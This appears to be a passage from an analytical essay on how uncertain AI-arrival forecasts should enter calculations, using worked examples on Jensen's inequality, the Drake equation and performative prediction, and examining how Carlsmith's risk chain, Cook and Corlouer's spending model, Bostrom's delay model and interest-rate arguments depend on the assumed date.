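Some disagreements wouldn't end even if everyone saw the private data. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argued in a July 2026 talk that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work (*What will be left for us to work on*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026). Anthropic's staff know better than he does how fast their models are improving, but they have no similar advantage in judging how hospitals, courts and factories will respond. A reader can therefore accept their account of the models and still keep a wide range of dates for when society will change.

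## What goes wrong when one guessed year is put into a calculation?

Most people who want a date for advanced AI need it to work out something else. A research institute may want to know whether a project will finish in time, and a government may want to know what a future benefit is worth today. They usually simplify the calculation by using a single year from a forecast. The result can be badly wrong even if the forecast is perfect and the year is its exact average.

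### Three possible dates

Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in 2, 12 or 40 years. These numbers are invented, but the long tail of late dates is typical of AI forecasts. The median is 12 years and the mean is (2 + 12 + 40) ÷ 3 = 18 years.

If AI is equally likely to arrive in 2, 12 or 40 years, the median is 12 years and the mean is 18. An institute is considering a safety project that takes ten years and is worthless if AI arrives first. The project looks certain to finish in time whether the institute plans with the median or the mean, but its true chance is 2/3 because AI might arrive in two years. A 15-year project looks certain to fail if the institute uses the median and certain to succeed if it uses the mean. Its true chance is 1/3, because it finishes in time only if AI takes 40 years.

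Now suppose that AI will bring a benefit worth $1 million on the day it arrives. Economists discount future money because people usually value it less the longer they have to wait for it. At a rate of 5% a year, $1 that arrives in t years is worth e^(−0.05t) dollars today. The benefit is worth $0.90 million today if AI takes 2 years, $0.55 million if it takes 12, and $0.14 million if it takes 40. The average is $0.53 million. Using the mean wait of 18 years instead gives e^(−0.05 × 18), or $0.41 million, which is almost a quarter too low.

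| Question | Using the median, 12 years | Using the mean, 18 years | Using all three dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the 10-year project finish in time? | Yes | Yes | 2/3 chance |
| Will the 15-year project finish in time? | No | Yes | 1/3 chance |
| What is the benefit worth today? | $0.55 million | $0.41 million | $0.53 million on average |
| What does a team cost until AI arrives, at $1 million a year? | $12 million | $18 million | $18 million on average |

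The median comes close to the true average on the third question only by luck. If the median were 30 years instead of 12, it would give $0.22 million, while the true average would be $0.42 million. No single year can be right on the first two questions, because any one year gives only a yes or no.

### Jensen's inequality

The result at the average input is generally not the average result. For one large class of calculations, a theorem that the mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906 gives the direction of the error. Let T be the uncertain arrival time, φ the calculation, and E the average weighted by probability. If φ is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards, then

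E[φ(T)] ≥ φ(E[T])

In words, the average of the results is at least as large as the result at the average. For a concave curve, which bends downwards, the inequality reverses. The two sides are equal if the curve is a straight line or T is known exactly.

Discounting is convex because the value falls steeply in the early years and then levels off. An arrival ten years early therefore adds more value than one ten years late takes away, so using the mean year gives too low a figure. The project question has a step instead of a smooth curve, so the theorem doesn't apply and the error can go either way. The mean year makes the 15-year project look certain to succeed and a 20-year project look certain to fail, though each has a 1/3 chance of success.

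The size of the error depends on how sharply the curve bends and how widely the dates are spread. *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* (Liao and Berg, 2017) gives upper and lower limits for the error, each equal to the variance of the input (here, the date) times a number that depends on the curve. The variance of the three dates is (16² + 6² + 22²) ÷ 3, or about 259. The limits for the error in the discounted benefit are therefore $0.09 million and $0.17 million, and the actual error is $0.12 million. The variance can be very large for AI forecasts whose late dates lie decades after the median.

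No single year is right for every calculation. At a 5% discount rate, using 12.7 years gives exactly the right value for the benefit, but the right figure is 16.7 years at 1% and 6.9 years at 20%. A planner needs the full forecast to work out which year to use.

The management scientist Sam Savage named this kind of mistake the "flaw of averages" in 2000. His usual example is a statistician who drowns in a river that is three feet deep on average. Savage (2002), in *The Flaw of Averages*, also describes a real case. In 1997 the US Weather Service forecast that the Red River in North Dakota would crest at 49 feet, and officials in Grand Forks based their flood plans on that figure, which was an average. The river rose above 50 feet and broke through the dikes, and the flood drove 50,000 people from their homes. A dike either holds or fails, just as a deadline is either met or missed, so the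 officials needed to know the chance of a higher crest more than they needed the average.

The length of a project is usually a guess as well. Suppose the institute's ten-year project is equally likely to take 5 years or 15, whatever happens with AI. Its chance of finishing before AI arrives is 2/3 if it takes 5 years and 1/3 if it takes 15, so overall it is 1/2. Larger projects do worse because a project isn't finished until its last task is, as the *Flaw of Averages Trilogy* explains. If the institute has to complete two such tasks side by side, there is only a one-in-four chance that both take 5 years. The average length rises to 12.5 years, and the chance of finishing before AI arrives falls to 42%. A planner who used only the single guesses of 12 years for AI and 10 for the project would see it finishing two years early, with no risk.

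### Several guesses multiplied: the Drake equation

Calculations with many guessed inputs can go much further wrong. Astronomers use the Drake equation to estimate N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

N = R* × fₚ × nₑ × fₗ × fᵢ × f_c × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, fₚ is the share of stars with planets, and nₑ is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the share of habitable planets that develop life, the share of those that develop intelligence, and the share of intelligent civilisations that we could detect. L is the number of years that a detectable civilisation lasts. People usually put in one best guess for each factor, and often get a large number of detectable civilisations. The fact that we have detected none then seems to need an explanation. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox,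 after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked, "Where are they?"

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a single guess for each uncertain factor. They first demonstrate this with an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars. They calculate the chance of a civilisation at any one star by multiplying nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, which gives a chance of one in a billion per star and about 100 civilisations in the galaxy. The probability that the galaxy is empty is then e^(−100), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead draw each factor at random from its range, many times over, the galaxy is empty in 21.45% of cases.

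The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but in the second, half of the draws give an expected number below about nine, and a few draws in the thousands pull the average up. In a simpler example, a galaxy with a 50% chance of 200 civilisations and a 50% chance of none also has an average of 100, yet it is empty half the time. The probability of an empty galaxy is roughly e^(−N), which is convex like the discounting curve, so this is Jensen's inequality again, with a far larger error.

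For the real equation, the team replaced the single guesses with ranges in two ways. In one, they collected the values that other researchers had published for each factor and combined them at random. In the other, they set ranges based on their own reading of the science:

| Source of the ranges | Mean N | Median N | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
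|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, combined at random | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| The team's own ranges | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |

The same calculation gives a 52% chance that the galaxy is empty, though a reader who saw only the mean of 27 million would expect a crowded one. Including the fact that nobody has detected any aliens raises the 52% to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on what kind of search one considers.

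The second row depends heavily on one judgement. Sandberg and colleagues assigned a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude to the rate at which life begins, which alone is enough to produce most of the effect. Even with every other factor at the most optimistic published value, they got a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. A biologist who believed she knew the rate to within a few orders of magnitude would get a very different answer. The 52% is therefore only as reliable as that range, although the arithmetic of the invented galaxy holds regardless.

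Estimates of AI risk that multiply a chain of guesses also put single figures into a calculation. Here, though, multiplying the average of each factor gives the correct overall probability of an event, provided the uncertainties in the factors are independent. That probability still doesn't show the range of uncertainty around it, which matters if a later step depends on it nonlinearly or jumps at a threshold.

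### Inputs that depend on each other

Using ranges doesn't help if the calculation treats related inputs as unrelated. Suppose the institute's yearly spending on preparation depends on how urgent AI seems. It will spend $10 million a year if AI is 2 years away, $6 million if it is 12 years away, and $2 million if it is 40 years away. Multiplying the average spending of $6 million a year by the average wait of 18 years gives a total of $108 million. But the three possible totals are $20 million, $72 million and $80 million, which average about $57 million.

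Both averages were correct, but their product was nearly twice the true figure. A simulation that drew the wait and the yearly spending separately from their full ranges would also get $108 million, because it would often combine a long wait with emergency-level spending.

The same mistake occurs with probabilities. The chance that two events both happen is the product of their separate chances only if neither affects the other. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* discusses a paediatrician who used this rule to calculate the chance of two crib deaths in one family, the Clarks. Children in a family share genes and a home, so one death may make a second more likely, and simple multiplication then gives too small a number. The correct rule for events A and B is

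P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Yudkowsky thinks that people who divide an event into stages often misjudge the chances of the later ones. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four. On Silver's figures his chance of passing the last two was 25%, while prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so his chances in the remaining ones should rise. Yudkowsky adds that this rise is hard to imagine in advance, even for someone who knows to allow for it.

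He also warns that people avoid extreme probabilities. A cautious person who never goes above 80% for any of ten stages can't get a result above 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, however likely the event is. At 95% a stage, the result would be 60%. A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same outcome.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is sound if each probability really assumes that the earlier stages have happened, so Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that the method never be used. He had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether frozen bodies could be revived. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already took the earlier stages into account and that he saw only one likely route. A forecaster in the same discussion recalled that the best participants in a large forecasting tournament had used stages all the time.

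### One guess counted twice

Inputs can also depend on each other because people copied them from the same source. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who quoted a timeline had worked one out, and that everyone's views might come from the same ten or so people. In the comments, Evan Gaensbauer wrote that around 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it, and the claim traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen or more reports amounted to only one forecast.

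Suppose a reader gives even odds that advanced AI will arrive by 2030. She then hears a forecast that is three times as likely to be made if AI will arrive by then as if it won't. Her odds should rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. Two more forecasts of the same strength, if independent, would raise them to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If the other two forecasters copied the first, she should stay at 75%.

Copying also makes a range too narrow. INSEAD Knowledge points out that a business may mistake closely clustered forecasts for a consensus when the experts are merely alike. An analyst who bases the range for a date on how much such experts disagree will underestimate the uncertainty, and the error will carry through every later step of the calculation.

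A copied opinion may be hard to recognise because it looks like a different kind of evidence. For example, an investor might forecast AI from a well-known forecaster's opinion and a company's plans for data centres. If the company drew up its plans after reading the same forecaster, the investor has used one opinion twice. Clarke recommends that people say whose view they are relying on when they give a date, and ask others how they arrived at theirs.

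### Forecasts that change what they predict

The calculations so far assume that publishing a forecast doesn't affect the event. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace doubts about this to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Traffic forecasts can have this effect, because drivers crowd onto the road that an app reports as clear. Other forecasts make themselves come true. A video site that expects a visitor to like a video will display it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

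AI forecasts could do either. A forecast of early danger might persuade governments to slow development, or it might persuade investors to pay for faster development. Suppose that AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every 10 percentage points in a published forecast lower the true chance by 4 points, because people become more cautious. If p is the published forecast, the true chance is

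R(p) = 0.6 − 0.4p

A forecaster who publishes 60% lowers the true chance to 36%, so her forecast is wrong as soon as people believe it. If she publishes 43%, the true chance becomes 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.43 ≈ 43%, which matches her forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that such a self-consistent forecast always exists if the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

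But political responses can be sudden. Suppose governments impose a pause whenever the forecast is above 50%, and a pause cuts the true chance from 60% to 20%. Any forecast above 50% then makes the chance 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 60%, so no forecast that could be published would be correct.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a formula for forecasts that make what they predict more likely, in which the true chance moves part of the way towards the published one. If the true chance is 40% and moves a quarter of the way, publishing 80% raises it to 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

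If people respond strongly enough to forecasts, two different forecasts could both come true. Suppose companies race whenever they expect AI soon and relax whenever they don't. Publishing either an 80% or a 20% chance that AI will arrive soon might then make that number accurate, though the two forecasts would lead to very different worlds. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly concludes that forecasters can always find well-calibrated predictions for events their predictions influence, but that these predictions aren't always desirable.

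People may respond to a forecast in ways that change when advanced AI arrives, even if the forecast gives a probability for every year. Forecasters can attach a condition, such as "no deliberate slowdown", which covers the most obvious response but not the extra investment that the forecast may attract. They could also estimate the response, but that would add another guess to the calculation.

### Changing one input at a time

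Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time, as in the table of dates for Kokotajlo's Automated Coder above. It is the simplest way to find out which guesses matter. Here are the ten-year project and the $1 million benefit from the three-date example:

| Change | Chance that the project finishes in time | Value of the benefit today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | $0.53 million |
| Earliest date is 6 years, not 2 | 67% | $0.47 million |
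| Middle date is 9 years, not 12 | 33% | $0.56 million |
| Last date is 100 years, not 40 | 67% | $0.49 million |
| Earliest date has a 50% chance and the others 25% each | 50% | $0.62 million |
| Discount rate is 2%, not 5% | 67% | $0.73 million |

Moving the middle date by three years halves the project's chance, but moving the last date by 60 years doesn't change it. An institute that wanted a better estimate of that chance should therefore study whether AI could arrive in nine years, and shouldn't spend anything on whether the late date is 40 years or 100. The discount rate affects the benefit more than any of the dates do, and no AI forecaster can supply that rate.

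An analyst who changes one input at a time can dismiss two changes that matter in combination. If the project takes five years instead of ten, its chance of finishing before AI arrives is still 67%, because it still fails if AI arrives in two years. If the earliest arrival date is six years away instead of two, the ten-year project's chance is also still 67%. With both changes, the project always finishes in time.

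### Sampling the whole range

Monte Carlo sampling, which Sandberg and colleagues used, varies all the inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a range of values with probabilities. A computer then draws one value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which the project finishes estimates the project's chance of finishing, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is.

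Sampling removes the flaw of averages, but the computer draws inputs independently unless the analyst specifies how they are related. To estimate the institute's spending correctly, it has to draw the arrival date first and then use the yearly spending for that date. The average total is then about $57 million instead of $108 million. Sandberg and colleagues treated the Drake factors as unrelated in their main calculation, and found that two plausible connections, such as life spreading from one planet to another, made only a modest difference.

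A large number of draws can also make a vague guess look precise. After a million draws, the ten-year project's estimated chance would typically be within 0.05 percentage points of 66.67%, but that margin covers only the error from random drawing. The equal chances for the three dates were made up, and raising the earliest date's chance from a third to a half lowers the project's chance by 17 points.

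Turning a forecaster's words into a single number also adds false precision. If a forecaster says that AI is "about a decade" away, an analyst can enter 10 years and report that the benefit is worth $606,531 today. If the forecaster meant 7 to 15 years, the value could be between $470,000 and $700,000, and "roughly half a million" would be a better description. Jill Tarter, an astronomer quoted by Sandberg and colleagues, called the Drake equation "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance". Sampling from ranges represents that ignorance better than single guesses do, but the analyst still has to choose the ranges.

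### When one year is good enough

A single date gives the right average result if it is the mean and the result changes by the same amount for every year of delay. For the team that costs $1 million a year, the mean wait of 18 years gives the correct average cost, but the median gives a figure that is wrong by $6 million. Even the mean is useless if the forecast includes any chance that AI never arrives.

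Using the mean date causes little error when the possible dates are close together, because almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough range. If the three dates were 17, 18 and 19 years away, using the mean for the $1 million benefit would cause an error of only about $340. People can therefore safely use a single date for many ordinary plans, such as the delivery of a machine that might be a few weeks late, but the AI forecasts described above rarely have such a narrow range.

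A wrong date also does no harm if every plausible date leads to the same decision. Suppose the institute has to pay now to secure the $1 million benefit. At a price of $100,000, it comes out ahead even if AI takes 40 years, because the benefit is then still worth $135,000 today. But at $450,000, an institute using the mean year would value the benefit at $410,000 and refuse, while one using the true average of $530,000 would accept, at least if it could afford to lose the money should AI come late.

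In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi applies a similar test to plans for AI. He rejects any plan that relies on superintelligence not arriving in 2027, and any plan that relies on the crucial events happening that year and has no fallback if they don't. A planner can run this test without choosing a year or even a full set of probabilities, but they need to know roughly how early and how late AI could plausibly arrive.

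## How much have published calculations depended on a guessed timeline?

Researchers have used AI timelines to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, to plan charitable spending and to work out how long to delay superintelligence. Economists have also tried to infer a timeline from interest rates. A different date would have changed the answer severalfold in some of these calculations and hardly at all in others.

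### Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated how likely it was that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By this he meant, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of any future humanity could still have. The AI systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make plans, and they understand what gaining power would do for them. He split the question into six steps and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

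| By 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
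| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% is the timeline estimate. Carlsmith doesn't argue for it in the report, but says it comes mainly from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on expert opinion and investigations at Open Philanthropy, where he worked. His references include Cotra's biological anchors report, so her underestimate of algorithmic progress may have influenced his figure too.

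Raising the 65% to 90% and keeping the other figures the same gives 7.1%, and raising it to 100% gives only 7.9%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Expecting AI earlier can't explain the whole increase, so he must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later step or added more for catastrophes that don't fit the six steps. In 2021 he had thought such catastrophes might add a percentage point or two.

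### Why the 65% shouldn't change alone

The later estimates in the chain are averages over every date at which the systems might become feasible before 2070. If the systems become feasible in 2030 rather than 2065, researchers have decades less time to learn how to make them safe, and the systems have 40 years instead of five in which to do harm before 2070. Carlsmith notes in his estimate of how hard safety will be that 50 years is a long time to make progress. Someone who expects AI much sooner than he did should therefore reconsider the later estimates as well.

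An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the systems become feasible before 2045, in which case the risk of catastrophe by 2070 is 14%. There is a 40% chance that they become feasible between 2045 and 2070, in which case the risk is 4%. The total is 0.25 × 14% + 0.40 × 4% = 5.1%, the same as Carlsmith's. Now change the timeline:

| Change to the timeline | Chance of feasibility by 2070 | Result of changing only that number | Result with early and late dates kept apart |
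|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 25 points move from late to early | 65% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| 25 points move from "not by 2070" to late | 90% | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| 25 points move from "not by 2070" to early | 90% | 7.1% | 8.6% |

In the second row, AI is expected much sooner but the chance of feasibility by 2070 hasn't changed, so Carlsmith's chain would not reflect any of the increase in risk. The correction may not always raise the estimate, because early AI might resemble systems that researchers already understand, which would make the early risk lower than in this example.

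Carlsmith also addressed Yudkowsky's general objection to such chains, that a long list of steps pushes the answer down. As a check, he re-estimated the argument in three steps and got 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%. Merging the last three steps lowered his estimate for them from 24.7% to 20%, whereas the objection predicts a rise. This is a weak test, because he already knew the answer from the longer version and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps. He also restated both versions as arguments that things will go well, but he just subtracted the same probabilities from 100%, so the results had to agree with the originals.

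When he used low and high estimates for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The high result is nearly eight times 5.1%, but changing the timeline could multiply the result by at most 1.5. Most of the uncertainty in his answer is therefore about whether people can build safe AI and correct their mistakes, not about when AI will come.

### When to spend money on AI safety

A funder who expects AGI soon has less reason to save. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how much of their money funders should spend each year. Unspent money earns a return, while spending buys safety research or influence over AI developers, both of which make the world better prepared. In the model, the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again.

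The model looks for the spending plan that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and d is a discount rate for other disasters that would make the work useless. The timeline, p(t), therefore weights every year in the calculation. These are the average shares of their money that funders should spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

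| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The last cell shows a range because the text gives both figures. For a hard problem, moving the median from 2050 to 2030 multiplies the recommended spending by five to seven. Greater difficulty raises the recommended spending if the median is 2030, but lowers it if the median is 2040 or 2050. One explanation is that funders facing a hard problem can let their money grow until they have enough to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve, but don't have time to do this if AGI is close.

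For every date in the table, the best plan in the model was to spend more than funders were spending, which was at most 3% of their money a year. But following that plan helps much less if AGI arrives late. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, it improves the outcome by 39% for a medium problem and a median arrival date of 2030, and by less than 2% for a hard problem and a median of 2050.

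Users enter a timeline as two points, such as a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, and the model draws a log-normal curve through them. This curve has a long right tail and is symmetrical when time is on a logarithmic scale. In October 2022 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2072, and no log-normal curve passes through all three points. Entering the two earlier points puts the 75% date in the early 2060s instead of 2072, while entering the two outer points moves the median to about 2042. That shift in the median is small compared with the 20-year range in the table, but users might not notice that they had caused it.

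The timeline is one of about 40 inputs to the model. Cook supplied the estimates and wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Halving the starting money, from $4 billion to $2 billion, lowers the model's measure of success from 0.317 to 0.219. The $4 billion was a rough share of the wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement, and over half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. This estimate, which had nothing to do with AI, failed the month after the model appeared, when Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed.

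The structure of a model can matter as much as its date. In an earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline, though its creator said outright that the model wasn't correct. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer's plans reach their highest spending after the most likely year for AGI. A commenter on the forum version wondered whether this counted against the whole model. It doesn't necessarily, because the most likely year may still have a fairly low probability, and a growing fund can do more later. But the late peak does show how much the plans rely on the later years of the forecast, which forecasters know least about.

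### How long to delay superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked which launch date would be best for people who are alive now. He left out the interests of future generations. Without superintelligence, he assumed, people have on average 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch that kills everyone with probability x still lengthens the average life if

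(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

If superintelligence would give people 1,400 more years of life instead of 40, developing it would raise their life expectancy at any risk of death below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would drop to 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting has a cost, because about 2.5% of people die each year in this model. If the risk of a launch today is p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, the best delay is

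t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Take a 50% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, so that r = 0.105. The expression in square brackets is then 2.68, and the delay is ln(2.68) ÷ 0.105 = 9.4 years. If the expression is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay.

Nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk, so Bostrom tried rates from zero to 99% a year. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these delays for a starting risk of 50%:

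| Yearly reduction in risk | Basic model | Future years discounted at 3% | Also, life after launch is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

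When safety improves by at least 10% a year, the advice is fairly stable. When it improves slowly, the advice ranges from launching now to waiting for generations, depending on how much people value distant years and how good they expect life to be. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the discount rate is quite high. His tables only partly support this. They cover 49 combinations of starting risk and safety progress, and a 3% discount rate raises the number where the recommended wait is more than 25 years, or forever, from 3 to 12.

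None of these versions needs an AI timeline, because they assume that people could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom added one later by supposing that AGI becomes available in 0, 5, 10 or 20 years. He then asked how long people should wait *after* that before using it widely. In this version, safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until AGI exists. Once researchers can study the real system, the rate is 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% for one more year, 5% for five more years, and 2% after that. The best pauses are:

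| AGI becomes available | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

For a 50% risk, a 20-year change in the timeline shortens the pause by only about five months. But the same few pause lengths recur because the recommended pause usually ends when one of the model's stages of progress does. The fastest stage ends after 0.3 years, or about four months, the next at 1.3 years, and the one after that at 6.3 years. The length of the pause therefore depends largely on Bostrom's guesses about how long each stage lasts. If fast progress lasted three years instead of 1.3, many of the recommended pauses would probably be longer.

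Bostrom found that the date of a medical breakthrough could matter more than the date AGI arrives. If medicine cut death rates to those of 20-year-olds before anyone launched superintelligence, far fewer people would die during the wait. For a 50% risk and AGI available now, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is decades away.

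Under most of these changes, a short pause once AGI exists is still worth more than the same pause earlier, because researchers can then test the real system. This assumes that safety work speeds up at that point. Bostrom sums up his advice as moving quickly towards AGI and slowing down before full deployment, but says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, a critic of the paper, reads it as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A better timeline can't settle their disagreement, because the answer depends first on the choice to count only people now alive.

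### Reading a timeline from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that investors' decisions about lending money for 30 years or more would reveal when they expect advanced AI. People have less reason to save now if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. Either belief should therefore raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation).

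A simple version of the theory is

real interest rate ≈ δ + x + γg

Here δ is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Real interest rates at 30- to 50-year maturities were low at the time, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either markets didn't expect transformative AI within that period or they were badly wrong. Someone who believes in short timelines has to accept that markets were badly wrong or reject the theory.

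The argument derives a date instead of starting from a guessed one, but it depends on other guesses. Suppose that impatience is 1%, extinction risk is zero, γ is 1, and growth is 2% a year until AI arrives. A 30-year real rate of 4.3% then implies average growth of 3.3%. If AI raises growth to 10%, that average fits an arrival in 25 years, since (25 × 2% + 5 × 10%) ÷ 30 = 3.3%. If AI raises growth only to 5%, it fits an arrival in about 17 years. The same interest rate therefore fits dates about eight years apart, and we can't tell from the rate alone which is right.

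A more serious objection is that the expectation of AI might lower interest rates. People who are unsure whether AI will enrich them or take their jobs may save more as a precaution. The gains may also go mainly to people who own shares, while those who buy safe bonds expect to do worse. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper that models investors who differ in this way. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) had already objected that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as a much longer life, people might save for them.

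Other assumptions have the opposite effect. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. Using typical AI timelines, he found one-year interest rates of 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Since expecting AI can lead to either very high rates or rates near zero under different reasonable assumptions, a low rate can't by itself rule out a short timeline.

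Market data also make the simple theory hard to accept. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 dates on which leading companies released AI models, from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the median Metaculus date for AGI moved earlier. Under the simple theory, this would mean that good news about AI progress made investors expect either slower growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year for an average release, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance.

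Andrews and Farboodi list several other explanations, including richer households saving more and government debt becoming safer, and say they can't distinguish between them with their data. Their test also depends on a timeline, because they used one Metaculus question to sort releases into good and bad news. Judged by other questions, such as whether AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040, even the "bad" releases looked like good news on average. The bond market seems to respond to AI, which is some evidence that investors take it seriously, but no one can yet convert that response into a year.

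### Where the date decided the answer

| Calculation | Change in the timeline | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's risk of catastrophe | Feasible by 2070: from 65% to 90% | From 5.1% to 7.1% |
| Cook and Corlouer's yearly spending, hard problem | Median AGI date: from 2050 to 2030 | From 5–6.5% to 35% |
| Cook and Corlouer's yearly spending, easy problem | Median AGI date: from 2050 to 2030 | From 15% to 25% |
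| Bostrom's pause, 50% starting risk | AGI available: from 20 years away to now | From 11 months to 1.3 years |
| Bostrom's pause, 80% starting risk | AGI available: from 20 years away to now | From 1.3 to 6.3 years |

The table omits the interest-rate argument because the date is its result, not an assumption. Among the other calculations, the assumed date mattered most where people had to act before AI arrived. In Cook and Corlouer's calculation, funders lose the chance to invest now and spend later if AGI arrives in 2030. The pause Bostrom considers begins only once AGI exists, so people can choose it without predicting the year.

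Carlsmith's result is insensitive to the guessed timeline partly because he chose 2070 as the deadline. Two forecasters with medians of 2030 and 2045 could both give a 90% chance by then, and his formula would use the same number for both. With a deadline of 2035, the first might say 70% and the second 20%, and their final answers would differ by a factor of 3.5 even if they agreed on every later step.

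## How can decisions be made without relying on one date?

A planner who doesn't rely on a single date still has to decide what to do first and how much to spend on it. The philosopher Toby Ord takes up this problem in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026). He says most people should have a broad timeline, which gives serious weight both to advanced AI arriving in the next few years and to a wait of several decades. He thinks the usual argument between "short" and "long" timelines is a mistake.

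### The case for a broad timeline

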